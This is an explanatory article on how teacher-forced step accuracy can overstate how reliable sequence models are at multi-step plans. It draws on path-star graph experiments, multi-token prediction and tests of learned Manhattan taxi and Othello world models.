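# Why teacher-forced accuracy can overstate the reliability of models that plan multi-step actions

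## Scoring each step against running the whole plan

A sequence model is a machine-learning system that predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. In large language models, the best-known kind, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The items can also be the turns of a taxi route, the motor commands of a robot arm or the clicks that fill in a web form, and a model produces a plan when it puts such items together to reach a goal. Developers usually train these models one step at a time on recorded or computed solutions, and the quickest way to grade them is also step by step. The usual measure is teacher-forced accuracy, the share of steps that the model predicts correctly when all the earlier steps in its input are correct. But users need to know whether a whole plan works when the model has to build on its own earlier steps, and a model with very high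 teacher-forced accuracy can still do badly at this.

### One errand, two models

Suppose a delivery robot has the task "buy bread, post the letter, come home". The recorded solution has five steps: walk to the bakery, buy bread, walk to the post office, post the letter, walk home. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next action. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose an action, picks the most probable one.

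During training, the model first receives only the task and predicts a first step. Suppose it predicts "walk home". The training procedure records the error and replaces the prediction with the correct step, "walk to the bakery", as input to the second prediction. It does the same at every later step, so the model always continues from the *reference history*, the correct earlier steps of the recorded solution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines this method, *teacher forcing*, as always giving the model the correct history instead of its own best guess. The name goes back to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), a paper on an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time.

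Trainers use teacher forcing mainly because it is fast. They have the whole solution on file, so the input to every step is known before the model predicts anything. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can therefore process all the steps of a 200-step plan in one parallel pass. Training on the model's own outputs would take 200 passes, one after another, because the input to step 200 includes the output of step 199. It would also run into missing labels, because the recording has right answers only for the situations that the recorded solution passed through. If the robot had gone home at step one, the recording would not show what it should do at step two.

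Theory also offers some support. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied an idealised transformer that learns from fully written-out solutions, and assumed that some setting of its weights reproduces every solution perfectly. Under those conditions, choosing any weights that match every step of every training solution requires close to the smallest number of examples that any learning rule could manage with in the worst case, and that number grows only logarithmically with solution length. The result does not address how hard it is to find such weights, and it does not cover the usual case of a model that gets most steps right and a few wrong.

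In use, a model has no recording to follow. It works through a *rollout*, a run in which its own outputs, and their effects on the environment, become its next inputs. Given the reference history for the errand, Model A wrongly predicts "walk to the post office" as the first step and gets the other four right. Model B makes its one mistake at the second step, where it predicts "walk to the post office" before the robot has bought any bread. Both have a teacher-forced accuracy of 80%. Suppose that in its rollout Model A walks to the post office, posts the letter, walks to the bakery, buys bread and goes home, while Model B walks to the bakery, walks to the post office without buying bread, posts the letter and goes home. Compared with the recording position by position, each rollout matches in one place out of five. The two models therefore get the same score on both measures, although only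 Model A completes the errand.

### Four differences behind the headline number

Yang and colleagues define both kinds of score. Their training loss is the fraction of next tokens the model gets wrong, averaged over all positions in all the training solutions, when it is given the reference history as input. Their end-to-end loss is the probability, over newly drawn problems, that the last token is wrong when the model generates the entire solution from its own outputs. The two definitions differ in four ways, and a headline step score can hide any of them.

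A large enough network can memorize its training solutions and predict every step of them correctly without having learned how to plan. Teacher-forced accuracy therefore means little unless we know whether it was measured on training examples or new problems.

A step score is an average over steps, but a plan that leaves no room for error succeeds only if every step is right. The average also includes many easy steps. Once the robot is in the bakery, "buy bread" is almost the only reasonable action, and if an action takes ten tokens to write, the first one or two determine most of the rest. A model can therefore score close to the maximum by getting right only the steps and tokens that involve no decision.

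The history in the model's input also differs, because it contains the reference steps when each step is scored and the model's own steps when the whole plan is run. After Model B's mistake, the robot is in the post office with no bread, and perhaps no training example shows a robot in that position. Researchers call the difference between the situations in the training data and those the model's own actions lead to *distribution shift*. *Exposure bias* is the harm caused by training a model only on reference histories and then running it on histories it produced itself. The arithmetic below shows that, for one common measure, exposure bias cannot explain why a model with a high step score plans badly, although it is often the first explanation people give.

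Finally, the standard of correctness changes. *Exact match* requires the whole output to equal the single reference solution, while *task success* accepts any valid route to the goal. Model A fails on exact match but succeeds at the task. A step score that counts its first move as an error therefore understates what the model can do, whereas averaging over easy steps and testing on training data both overstate it.

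### What a step score implies for a long plan

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. It then completes a plan of H steps with probability p^H. The number of steps in a task is its *horizon*. To find the horizon a model can handle at a chosen success rate s, we set p^H equal to s and take logarithms, which gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, rounded up to a whole number, for the first task length at which success drops below s.

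| Step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% | Length at which success falls below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 0.0035% | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 99% | 81.8% | 13.4% | 69 steps | 11 steps |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 81.9% | 693 steps | 106 steps |

A plan with 20 actions of ten tokens each has 20 steps if we count actions and 200 if we count tokens. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per action has an 81.8% chance of getting the whole plan right, while a model with 99% accuracy per token has a 13.4% chance. Anyone publishing an accuracy figure therefore needs to specify whether it is per action or per token.

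*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses the same example to calculate the chance of failure. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is just over 0.86. Critics of language models have often used this argument to claim that long outputs must go wrong. Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to show how much small gains in accuracy matter. When errors are rare, the horizon at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore looks like diminishing returns on a single-step benchmark, but it may determine whether a model is usable for a long task.

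Bachmann and Nagarajan object to the pessimistic reading. The formula assumes that the model has learned an accurate step predictor but fails when carrying out what it has learned. If that is the only problem, a program wrapped around the model could check each step, back up after an error and try another action to recover a good plan. The assumption that mistakes go unrepaired therefore applies to the whole system, including any such program. They consider it a more serious possibility that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate step predictor in the first place.

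### How errors cluster

The assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate is convenient but usually false. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and in their experiments step accuracy falls as a task goes on. Even if average step accuracy stayed constant, it would not determine how many plans are good.

Suppose a model is tested under teacher forcing on 100 plans of 20 steps each and gets 100 of the 2,000 steps wrong. Its step accuracy is 95%. If each plan contains exactly one error, no plan is flawless. If the model gets every step wrong in five plans, the other 95 are flawless. A single plan can contain 20 errors because teacher forcing returns the model to the reference after each mistake. If the errors are independent, about 36 plans are flawless. Step accuracy alone can't distinguish between these cases.

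If the average error rate is e over plans of H steps, the share of flawless plans lies between 1 − He, or zero if that is negative, and 1 − e. These bounds hold whether or not errors at different steps are independent. At 99% accuracy, between 80% and 99% of 20-step plans are flawless, but for 200-step plans the share can be anything from zero to 99%. An accuracy of 99.9% guarantees that at least 98% of 20-step plans and at least 80% of 200-step plans are flawless. A very high step score is therefore strong evidence about whole plans when they are short, but may be almost no evidence when they are long.

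When some plans are harder than others, the share completed without error is higher than the formula gives. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of the plans and is 90% accurate per step, with independent errors, in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step plans without error, compared with 36% if every plan were equally hard. A hard step that recurs in every plan lowers the share instead. A model that always gets the first step wrong and the other nineteen right scores 95% but never completes a plan without error.

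*ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) gives an exact version of the formula that does not assume independent errors. By the chain rule, the probability of a perfect rollout is the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)… over all the steps, where e₁ is the error rate at the first step, e₂ is the error rate at the second step among runs with a correct first step, and so on. These conditional rates can differ greatly from the average error rate. In the earlier case, each of the 100 plans contains one error. If those errors are spread evenly over the 20 positions, five at each, then every position has a teacher-forced accuracy of 95%. But among plans with no earlier error, 5 in 100 fail at the first step, 5 in 95 at the second, and 5 in 90 at the third. At the twentieth step only five such plans remain, and all five fail.

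The experiments in *ROTE* suggest that errors do cluster heavily. Chen and colleagues trained 640 small networks of eight designs to continue repeating strings of letters, at five levels of complexity, and then had each network generate 100 withheld letters from its own output. At the fourth level, the mean teacher-forced accuracy on test data across all designs was 92.2%. If errors were independent, that accuracy would yield about three perfect rollouts in 10,000. Yet the three best designs together failed in only 22 of their 240 rollouts across all levels, so even if all 22 failures were at the fourth level, at least 26 of the 128 rollouts there were perfect. Some networks had evidently learned their string and others had not, and the average combined the two groups. These results come from a modest setting. The networks had at most a few million parameters, the withheld letters repeated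 a pattern the networks had already seen, and teacher-forced accuracy was measured on an earlier stretch of the same string.

### Exact match does not depend on the model's own mistakes

Under greedy decoding, the share of rollouts that exactly match the reference equals the share of sequences in which every teacher-forced step is correct. Later mistakes caused by the model's earlier errors therefore cannot explain why rollouts match the reference less often than step scores suggest.

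To prove the equivalence, let f be the model, x the task, z₁, z₂, … the reference steps and y₁, y₂, … the steps of the rollout. Greedy decoding makes f deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Suppose first that every teacher-forced prediction is right, so that f produces zₜ whenever its input is x followed by the earlier reference steps. The first step of the rollout has only x as its input, so y₁ = z₁. The input to the second step is then x and z₁, as under teacher forcing, so y₂ = z₂, and the argument repeats to the end of the plan. Conversely, suppose the rollout reproduces the reference. Then at every step the input was x followed by the earlier reference steps, and the output was the next reference step, so every teacher-forced prediction is right. Yang and colleagues use this equivalence as one line of a longer proof.

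By the same reasoning, if the first teacher-forced error comes at step seven, the rollout follows the reference for six steps and then makes the same error. The two procedures perform the same computation up to and including the first wrong step, so an evaluator can find the exact-match rate, and the point at which each plan leaves the reference, from a single teacher-forced pass without generating anything. When the model instead samples each step in proportion to its probabilities, its chance of producing the reference is the product of the probabilities it gives to the reference steps given the reference history, which is how Jurafsky and Martin compute the probability of any sequence.

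When exact match in rollout falls far below teacher-forced accuracy on the same held-out plans, the whole gap arises because teacher-forced accuracy averages over steps, while exact match requires every step to be correct. Exposure bias contributes nothing to the gap, because the model's own history matters only after its first departure from the reference. From then on, that history can greatly affect partial credit, since after one wrong step a model may keep making errors or get the next ninety steps right. It also determines whether the model recovers and therefore, in many settings, whether it completes the task.

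Chen and colleagues present their rollouts as a test of how stable a learned rule is when a model works from its own output. That describes their distance measure, which records how far the generated string strays from the true one, but not their count of perfect rollouts, because a rollout stops being perfect at its first wrong letter, when the history is still correct. In a smaller comparison at the highest complexity level, with all networks at about 200,000 parameters, RWKV had a lower average step loss (0.039) than two older recurrent designs, the GRU (0.047) and the LSTM (0.056). Yet RWKV reproduced only five of the eight test strings, while the GRU and the LSTM each reproduced all eight. RWKV's average loss did not reveal the first wrong letter in each of its three failures, and its own faulty output can explain only the errors that came after it. Eight runs per design are too few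 to rank the designs, but they show that a model with a lower average step loss can fail on more rollouts.

### Where the equality fails

The proof holds only if the two procedures compute the same function, but in practice they may differ slightly. Yang and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Real hardware rounds numbers, and a parallel pass over a whole sequence may add them in a different order from step-by-step generation, which can flip the choice between two almost equally probable actions. The evaluator also has to count the marker that ends a plan as a step. Otherwise a model that gets every action right but then keeps acting will pass the teacher-forced test and fail the rollout.

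A random environment breaks the equality more thoroughly. Many planning models receive observations between their actions, such as a camera image, a web page, or a customer's reply. The recording contains the observations from only one occasion. If the bakery is closed today, the robot's history differs from the reference even though the model has made no error. A teacher-forced score on the recording then contains no information about what the model will do next.

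When a task has several valid answers, the equality still holds for the one reference on file, but exact match no longer measures task success. If the scorer accepts any valid solution, a rollout can follow one that the teacher-forced pass never visited, as Model A's did. Yang and colleagues note that a different chain of reasoning can still reach the correct answer, and prove that the error rate on final answers never exceeds the error rate on whole reference solutions. Likewise, for a planner in a predictable environment, the task success rate is at least the share of plans with every teacher-forced step right, as long as the reference plans themselves work. Only a rollout can measure how far the success rate exceeds that share, because the difference depends on what the model does after leaving the reference.

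## Path-star graphs: perfect training accuracy, plans no better than guessing

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a route-finding task, with only one real decision, to show that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate step predictor. A *path-star graph* consists of numbered points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges). Several arms of equal length leave a central start node and never meet. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then names the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model must output that arm's nodes in order from start to goal.

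Suppose a small graph has start node 7 and two arms, 7→12→40→3 and 7→25→8→61. If the goal is 61, the right answer is 7, 25, 8, 61. A solver working forwards has to follow both arms to see which one ends at 61. Working backwards is easier because only one edge leads into each node on the arm, so the solver can go from 61 to 8, then to 25, which is next to the start. The prompt contains the whole graph, so a model could in principle do this search internally before it outputs anything.

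### The experiment

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples, choosing node numbers at random from 100 possibilities and shuffling the edges each time. The test graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length, so unfamiliar problem sizes cannot explain a failure. They trained three models: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer that started from random weights; GPT-2 large, a 36-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent model that keeps a running summary of its input. They trained the models until they predicted every token of the training answers correctly. This usually took about ten passes through the data for GPT-2 large, while the other two trained for up to 500.

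The models then generated paths for new graphs, predicting each step from their own earlier output. Each graph has only one valid route, so exact match and task success are the same. The three models found the right path 48.5% to 49.8% of the time on graphs with two arms of five nodes (counting the start node), 19.1% to 20.2% of the time with five such arms, and 8.1% to 10.3% of the time with ten. Picking an arm at random would give 50%, 20% and 10%. The models had learned to write out an arm but not to tell which arm leads to the goal. Graphs with 20 arms were an exception, because all three models struggled to fit even the training examples, and their success rates ranged from zero to 3.5%.

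### The Clever Hans cheat

Teacher forcing causes this failure by revealing the correct earlier nodes. When the model predicts the node after 25, the reference history in its input already includes 25, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 25 and copy the node at the other end, 8. The same lookup gives every later node without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a show horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof but was picking up cues from its trainer. More training data would not remove the cheat, because copying works on every possible path-star graph.

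All the nodes after the first are therefore *forced tokens*, because the edge list leaves only one possibility once the previous node is known. The first node after the start is a *decision token*. The edge list allows one candidate per arm, and only the goal determines which is right.

The cheat predicts the later nodes correctly, but it removes the training signal that could have taught the model to search. To choose the first node, a model has to trace the arm back from the goal by chaining several lookups inside its layers. Predicting the later nodes could help it learn this chain one link at a time, since 8 is one lookup back from the goal and 25 is two. But once the model can predict 8 by copying forwards from 25, it makes almost no error on 8. Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors, so predicting 8 no longer helps it learn to trace backwards.

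The model then has to learn the entire chain from the first node alone. If one lookup is wrong, the search ends at an arbitrary node, and the prediction is as bad as if every lookup had been wrong. If the model could use any of ten operations at each of five links, there would be 100,000 possible chains, and the error would not show which ones were nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the number of links. They also list cases in which the assumptions fail, such as very short arms or earlier training on a similar search.

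The 100% training accuracy included the first node, which the models could not work out on new graphs, so they must have memorised the right choice for each training graph.

### Testing the explanation

To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node as the first node and let it continue. On every graph shape except the one with 20 arms, the models followed that arm to its end in 95.9% to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. When GPT-Mini received the correct first node, its accuracy on the rest of the path barely fell, even with arms of 40 nodes. Accumulating errors therefore caused almost none of the failures. The models failed at the first node, which they got right about as often as chance on new graphs.

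Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested whether the copying had drawn training towards a bad solution for a first node that would otherwise be easy to learn. They trained GPT-2 large to output only the first node, and it still did no better than chance. The first node is hard to learn without the training signal from the later nodes, and the model loses that signal when it learns to copy them.

They then changed the training in two ways. *Teacherless training* replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with a repeated dummy symbol, so the model can't copy from them and has to predict the whole path from the prompt. The other change keeps teacher forcing but reverses the answer, so the model works from the goal back to the start. The table gives percentage results for GPT-2 large on new graphs. Arm lengths include the start node. The "first node only" column gives accuracy on that node, and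 the last three columns give the share of complete paths that were correct.

| Graph | Random guess | First node only | Standard training | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 50.4 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
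| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training also solved graphs with two arms of ten nodes, so it worked on four of the six shapes Bachmann and Nagarajan tried. On five arms of five nodes, accuracy rose earlier for the later nodes than for the first, as expected if the model was learning to trace the path back from the goal. But success depended heavily on the model. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph and Mamba solved none, and in most of the failures the models could not fit the training data either. The experiment shows that a model can learn the first node when copying is impossible, but teacherless training is not a dependable remedy.

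Reversing the answer worked much more widely. GPT-Mini and Mamba both scored above 96% on every shape except 20-arm graphs. Only one edge leads into each node, so tracing the path backwards involves no difficult decision. These results show that the models can learn the individual lookups, which makes their failure on the forward version more striking, but they do not show that the models can plan forwards.

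### How the average hides the decision

The figures in this paragraph are calculated, not measured. If a model guessed the first node and copied the rest correctly, on graphs with two arms and 49 nodes after the start in each arm, its teacher-forced accuracy on held-out graphs would be (0.5 + 48)/49, or 99.0%, and it would find the right path 50% of the time. With ten arms, its teacher-forced accuracy would be (0.1 + 48)/49, or 98.2%, and it would find the right path 10% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the same accuracies would give success rates of about 60% and 40%.

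Longer arms raise step accuracy without improving the plans. With ten arms and four nodes after the start in each, the same model would have a step accuracy of 77.5%. With 49 nodes in each, its step accuracy would be 98.2%, but it would still pick the right arm only one time in ten. Reporting accuracy on the first node separately would reveal the problem without a rollout, because the model has not yet generated any output at that point.

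### Why checking each step does not help

A program that checks each step and backs up after errors can correct mistakes when a model has learned to plan. On a path-star graph, it detects no error until the arm ends at the wrong node, because every move follows a real edge. If the program then returns to the start, the model's predictions don't help it choose among the remaining arms, because the model never learned to connect the first node with the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no repair added after training can recover a plan from such a model.

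A program that can recognise the goal could, however, try every arm, which would take at most ten attempts with ten arms. The program would then be doing the search, with the model only reading off edges. Trying every arm is practical here because the task has a single decision. With ten options at each of five successive decisions, there could be 100,000 routes to try.

### Is next-token prediction at fault?

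Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the failure on next-token training itself. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the task's setup is at fault and that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million new graphs per run. Without further changes, they still did no better than chance, even on graphs of just nine nodes.

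Several changes to training did work on small graphs. These included hiding some of the correct earlier nodes in the input or replacing them with random ones, mixing different arm lengths, and naming any node on the arm as the goal instead of always the last one. Frydenlund also found that models trained on branching trees could solve path-star graphs, although training directly on path-star graphs had failed.

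Mixing lengths and varying the goal both leave the cheat available, since the model can still use each node to find the next. A model can therefore learn the task even when the cheat isn't blocked. Frydenlund argues that these changes break the problem into smaller ones. When the goal is two nodes from the start, the model can find the first node with a single backward lookup, and it can build up to longer searches from there. In the original task, every training example requires the full chain of lookups.

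A further experiment suggests that models have difficulty tracing an arm. Frydenlund had models first write out the first and last node of every arm as a pair, which involves no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models listed the right nodes for the pairs and put them in order, but generally failed to match first nodes with last nodes. Frydenlund concludes that the path-star task is hard because models must reconstruct the arms, and questions whether it tests planning at all. The result also fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that chained lookups are hard to learn without help on the intermediate steps.

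Frydenlund's results refute the strong claim that teacher forcing cannot teach this task, but none of the remedies kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. When Frydenlund returned to the original experiment's fixed training set, 100 node labels and a goal given after the edge list, varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Both sides agree that models trained the standard way on the original task end up guessing, but they disagree about how far that failure extends to other tasks.

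### Predicting further ahead

*Multi-token prediction* keeps the reference history in the input but trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. At the start node, the model must predict the second node of the path as well as the first, and it cannot copy the second because it has not yet seen the first. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Training the model to predict one extra token brought accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Both trained models generated their answers one token at a time.

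Huang and colleagues also analysed how the extra prediction helps in a simplified two-layer transformer, on graphs with two arms of three nodes each. In such a short path, the extra token predicted from the start node is the goal, which is already in the prompt. The first layer can therefore learn to pick out the goal on its own, and the second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to it. Under next-token training, neither layer gets a useful signal until the other has learned its task. The proof covers only this small model, but they found a similar attention pattern in an eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes each.

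They then tried binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node, so copying no longer works. Next-token training began to succeed and improved with more data and larger models, which supports the view that the cheat had caused its earlier failure. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so its advantage cannot come only from blocking the cheat.

Its success depends on the size of the graph and on how far ahead the model predicts. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, used 300,000 training graphs and 30 node labels. Models trained to predict two tokens solved graphs with three arms of three nodes but reached only 59% on three arms of five. Models trained to predict four tokens solved both, along with five arms of three nodes, but reached only 19.5% on five arms of five, no better than guessing.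 Zuhri and colleagues' own method reached 100% on all four graphs. It gives the model an easier target, which is to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear rather than predict the exact position of each. Frydenlund also compared three ways of predicting future nodes and found that a ranking objective worked best.

Among these later methods, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result under the original conditions. During training, a small additional network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. With 200,000 examples and 100 labels, this method solved close to 100% of graphs with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven. Multi-token prediction did not do so on all three. Teoh and colleagues note that two rival methods had earlier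 succeeded under easier conditions, with 50 labels and new graphs throughout training. Their own test also had some help, because they set the prediction range for each graph to reach from the start to the goal.

Models have therefore solved the original task on some small and medium-sized graphs. In these experiments, they solved graphs with two arms of 20 nodes each or 20 arms of five nodes each only when the answer was reversed.

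### How much the task resembles real planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author has to settle on a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but they ran no experiments on stories or on very large models. They did find a milder effect in three-digit addition, where teacherless training needed fewer training steps than the standard method.

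Evidence from other puzzles is mixed. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by training models to predict seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that turns given numbers into a target number, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Using a different Countdown set-up, Teoh and colleagues raised accuracy from 33.1% with next-token training to 58.7% with next-latent prediction. The gains largely disappeared on general language tests, where models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.8% accuracy with next-token training and 59.2% with the better next-latent version.

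Frydenlund argues that path-star graphs are a poor way to compare planning methods, because small details of the set-up determine whether a model learns and the node numbers carry no meaning. These are good reasons not to use the task to estimate how often language models fail to plan. Real plans vary in length and usually contain several decisions, and that kind of variation made the task learnable in Frydenlund's experiments. The case against relying on average step accuracy does not depend on this dispute, because both sides found models that could copy forced tokens but still guessed at the decision.

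Whether the graph is in the prompt also matters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single fixed path-star graph and left the edge list out of the prompt. The models learned the individual edges, in both directions, and the full paths to some of the arm ends, and were then tested on paths to the remaining ends. Next-token training succeeded on graphs with thousands of nodes. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models trained to predict only the first node on 75% of the arms predicted it for the other arms with up to 100% accuracy.

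Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this success to how the models stored the graph. Each model represented a node as a list of numbers, and nodes on the same arm ended up with similar lists. The model could choose the first node by comparing its list with the goal's, without following the arm back link by link. The researchers do not fully explain why training produces this arrangement. Teoh and colleagues also tested next-latent prediction on finding taxi routes through Manhattan. That task is closer to this version of the path-star task, because the model has to learn one fixed street map from its training routes.

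## Taxi routes in Manhattan: legal next turns, failure after detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer can learn the street map of Manhattan from driving directions alone. Each training example gives a starting intersection, a destination, a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east", and a marker that ends the ride. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

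Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first contains 2.9 million shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. For the second, they randomly lengthened the streets to imitate traffic and recomputed the shortest paths, which gave 31 million "noisy" shortest paths. The third contains 91 million random walks, in which the taxi takes a random exit at every intersection. They trained a small model (89 million parameters) and a large one (1.5 billion) on each set and kept the one that did better on held-out rides, which was the small model for shortest paths and the large one for the other two sets.

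### Legal turns and complete routes

The *next-token test* gives the model the correct beginning of a held-out ride and checks whether its most probable next turn is legal. A turn is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction, and ending the ride is legal only at the destination. The test uses teacher forcing, but it is more lenient than teacher-forced accuracy because any legal turn counts, even if the recorded ride took a different one. All three models' scores rounded to 100%, although none was perfect. A simple classifier could also identify the taxi's current intersection from each model's internal activity more than 90% of the time.

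The models did almost as well when they generated whole routes. Vafa and colleagues gave them pairs of starts and destinations that had not appeared in training, and 96% to 99% of the resulting routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. So step accuracy did not overstate reliability on ordinary rides. Rides in the shortest-path set average about 38 turns. If errors were independent, a model would need a step accuracy of about 99.97% to complete 99% of those rides, which also rounds to 100%.

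### Replacing some of the turns

In the *detour test*, the model again drives the whole route, but at each step the experimenters have a fixed probability of replacing its turn with another legal one. They choose the replacement at random or, in the adversarial version, use the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. They also make sure the taxi can still reach its destination within the 100-turn limit. The table shows the percentage of rides that were valid at each detour rate.

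| Training data | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

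At a detour rate of 1% per turn, the chance of at least one detour in a 38-turn ride is 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32%. The shortest-path model failed on 31% of rides at this rate, so a single detour was apparently enough to make it fail on most of the rides that had one. This estimate is rough because rides vary in length and the 31% figure has a standard error of five percentage points. A larger test gave almost the same result. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, retrained a model of the same size on the shortest-path data and ran 1,000 trials. It produced valid routes 99.3% of the time without detours and 69.2% of the time with random detours at a rate of 1%.

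### Wrong maps that give legal turns

A model can pass the next-token test and fail after a detour because many wrong maps match the true one along ordinary routes. Suppose intersections A and B both have exits to the north and the east. A driver who goes north from A can then turn east, but a driver who goes north from B can only turn west. A model that confuses A with B still chooses a legal turn at both. Its mistake shows up one turn later, and only if the taxi goes north. If every training ride through B goes east, training never corrects the mistake and ordinary test rides never reveal it, but a detour to the north does.

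Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example based on Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns. In their version, play continues until the board is full, so the only illegal move is dropping a disc into a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

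They therefore designed two tests that cover more than the next turn. *Sequence distinction* measures whether a model separates two situations. In the street example, "north, then east" is legal from A but not from B, so a model given one route ending at A and another ending at B should accept this continuation only after the route to A. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model accepts after only the correct route. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts after only one route that really are legal after only that route.

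*Sequence compression* measures whether a model treats a situation the same way regardless of the route the taxi took to reach it. Going north and then east around a block leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so if the destination is also the same, the legal continuations are identical. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and counted a failure if the model rejected any of them after the other.

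The shortest-path model passed the compression test in only 10% of cases, the noisy shortest-path model in 5% and the random-walk model in 50%. On distinction, the random-walk model had 99% precision and 100% recall. The shortest-path model had 35% precision and 20% recall, and the noisy version did about as badly. The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, but 50% when they looked further ahead.

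They also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. Even the random-walk model's map contained impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. As a control, they inserted errors at the same rate into correct routes, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model had learned an incoherent map, not just that it made occasional mistakes.

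Language models had a similar weakness on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way in only 21% of cases.

### Othello and the breadth of training data

Vafa and colleagues repeated the detour test on Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on the whole position. They used two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. The two models did about equally well on the next-token test, and 100% of the games they produced without detours were valid.

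When moves were replaced with random ones at a rate of 1%, the championship model's share of valid games fell to 66%. At 10% it fell to 5%, and at 25% to 1%. The model trained on synthetic games stayed between 97% and 99% at every rate up to 50%. On the compression test, the championship model scored 0% and the synthetic one scored 98%.

Variety in the training data is a plausible reason for both sets of results. Strong players rarely make pointless moves and shortest paths never double back, so expert data contain few examples of what to do after a strange move, while random data contain many. In the taxi experiment, however, the random-walk model also had about 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path model and about 17 times as many parameters. The noisy shortest-path model helps separate these explanations because it was as large as the random-walk model and had about 14 times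 as much data as the shortest-path model. It still handled detours no better than the shortest-path model, so more data of the same narrow kind evidently did not help.

Changing the training method only slightly improved models trained on narrow data. Zhong and colleagues tried multi-token prediction, then added training targets for the model's internal states. Their best version scored 73.3% at a detour rate of 1%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary next-token training.

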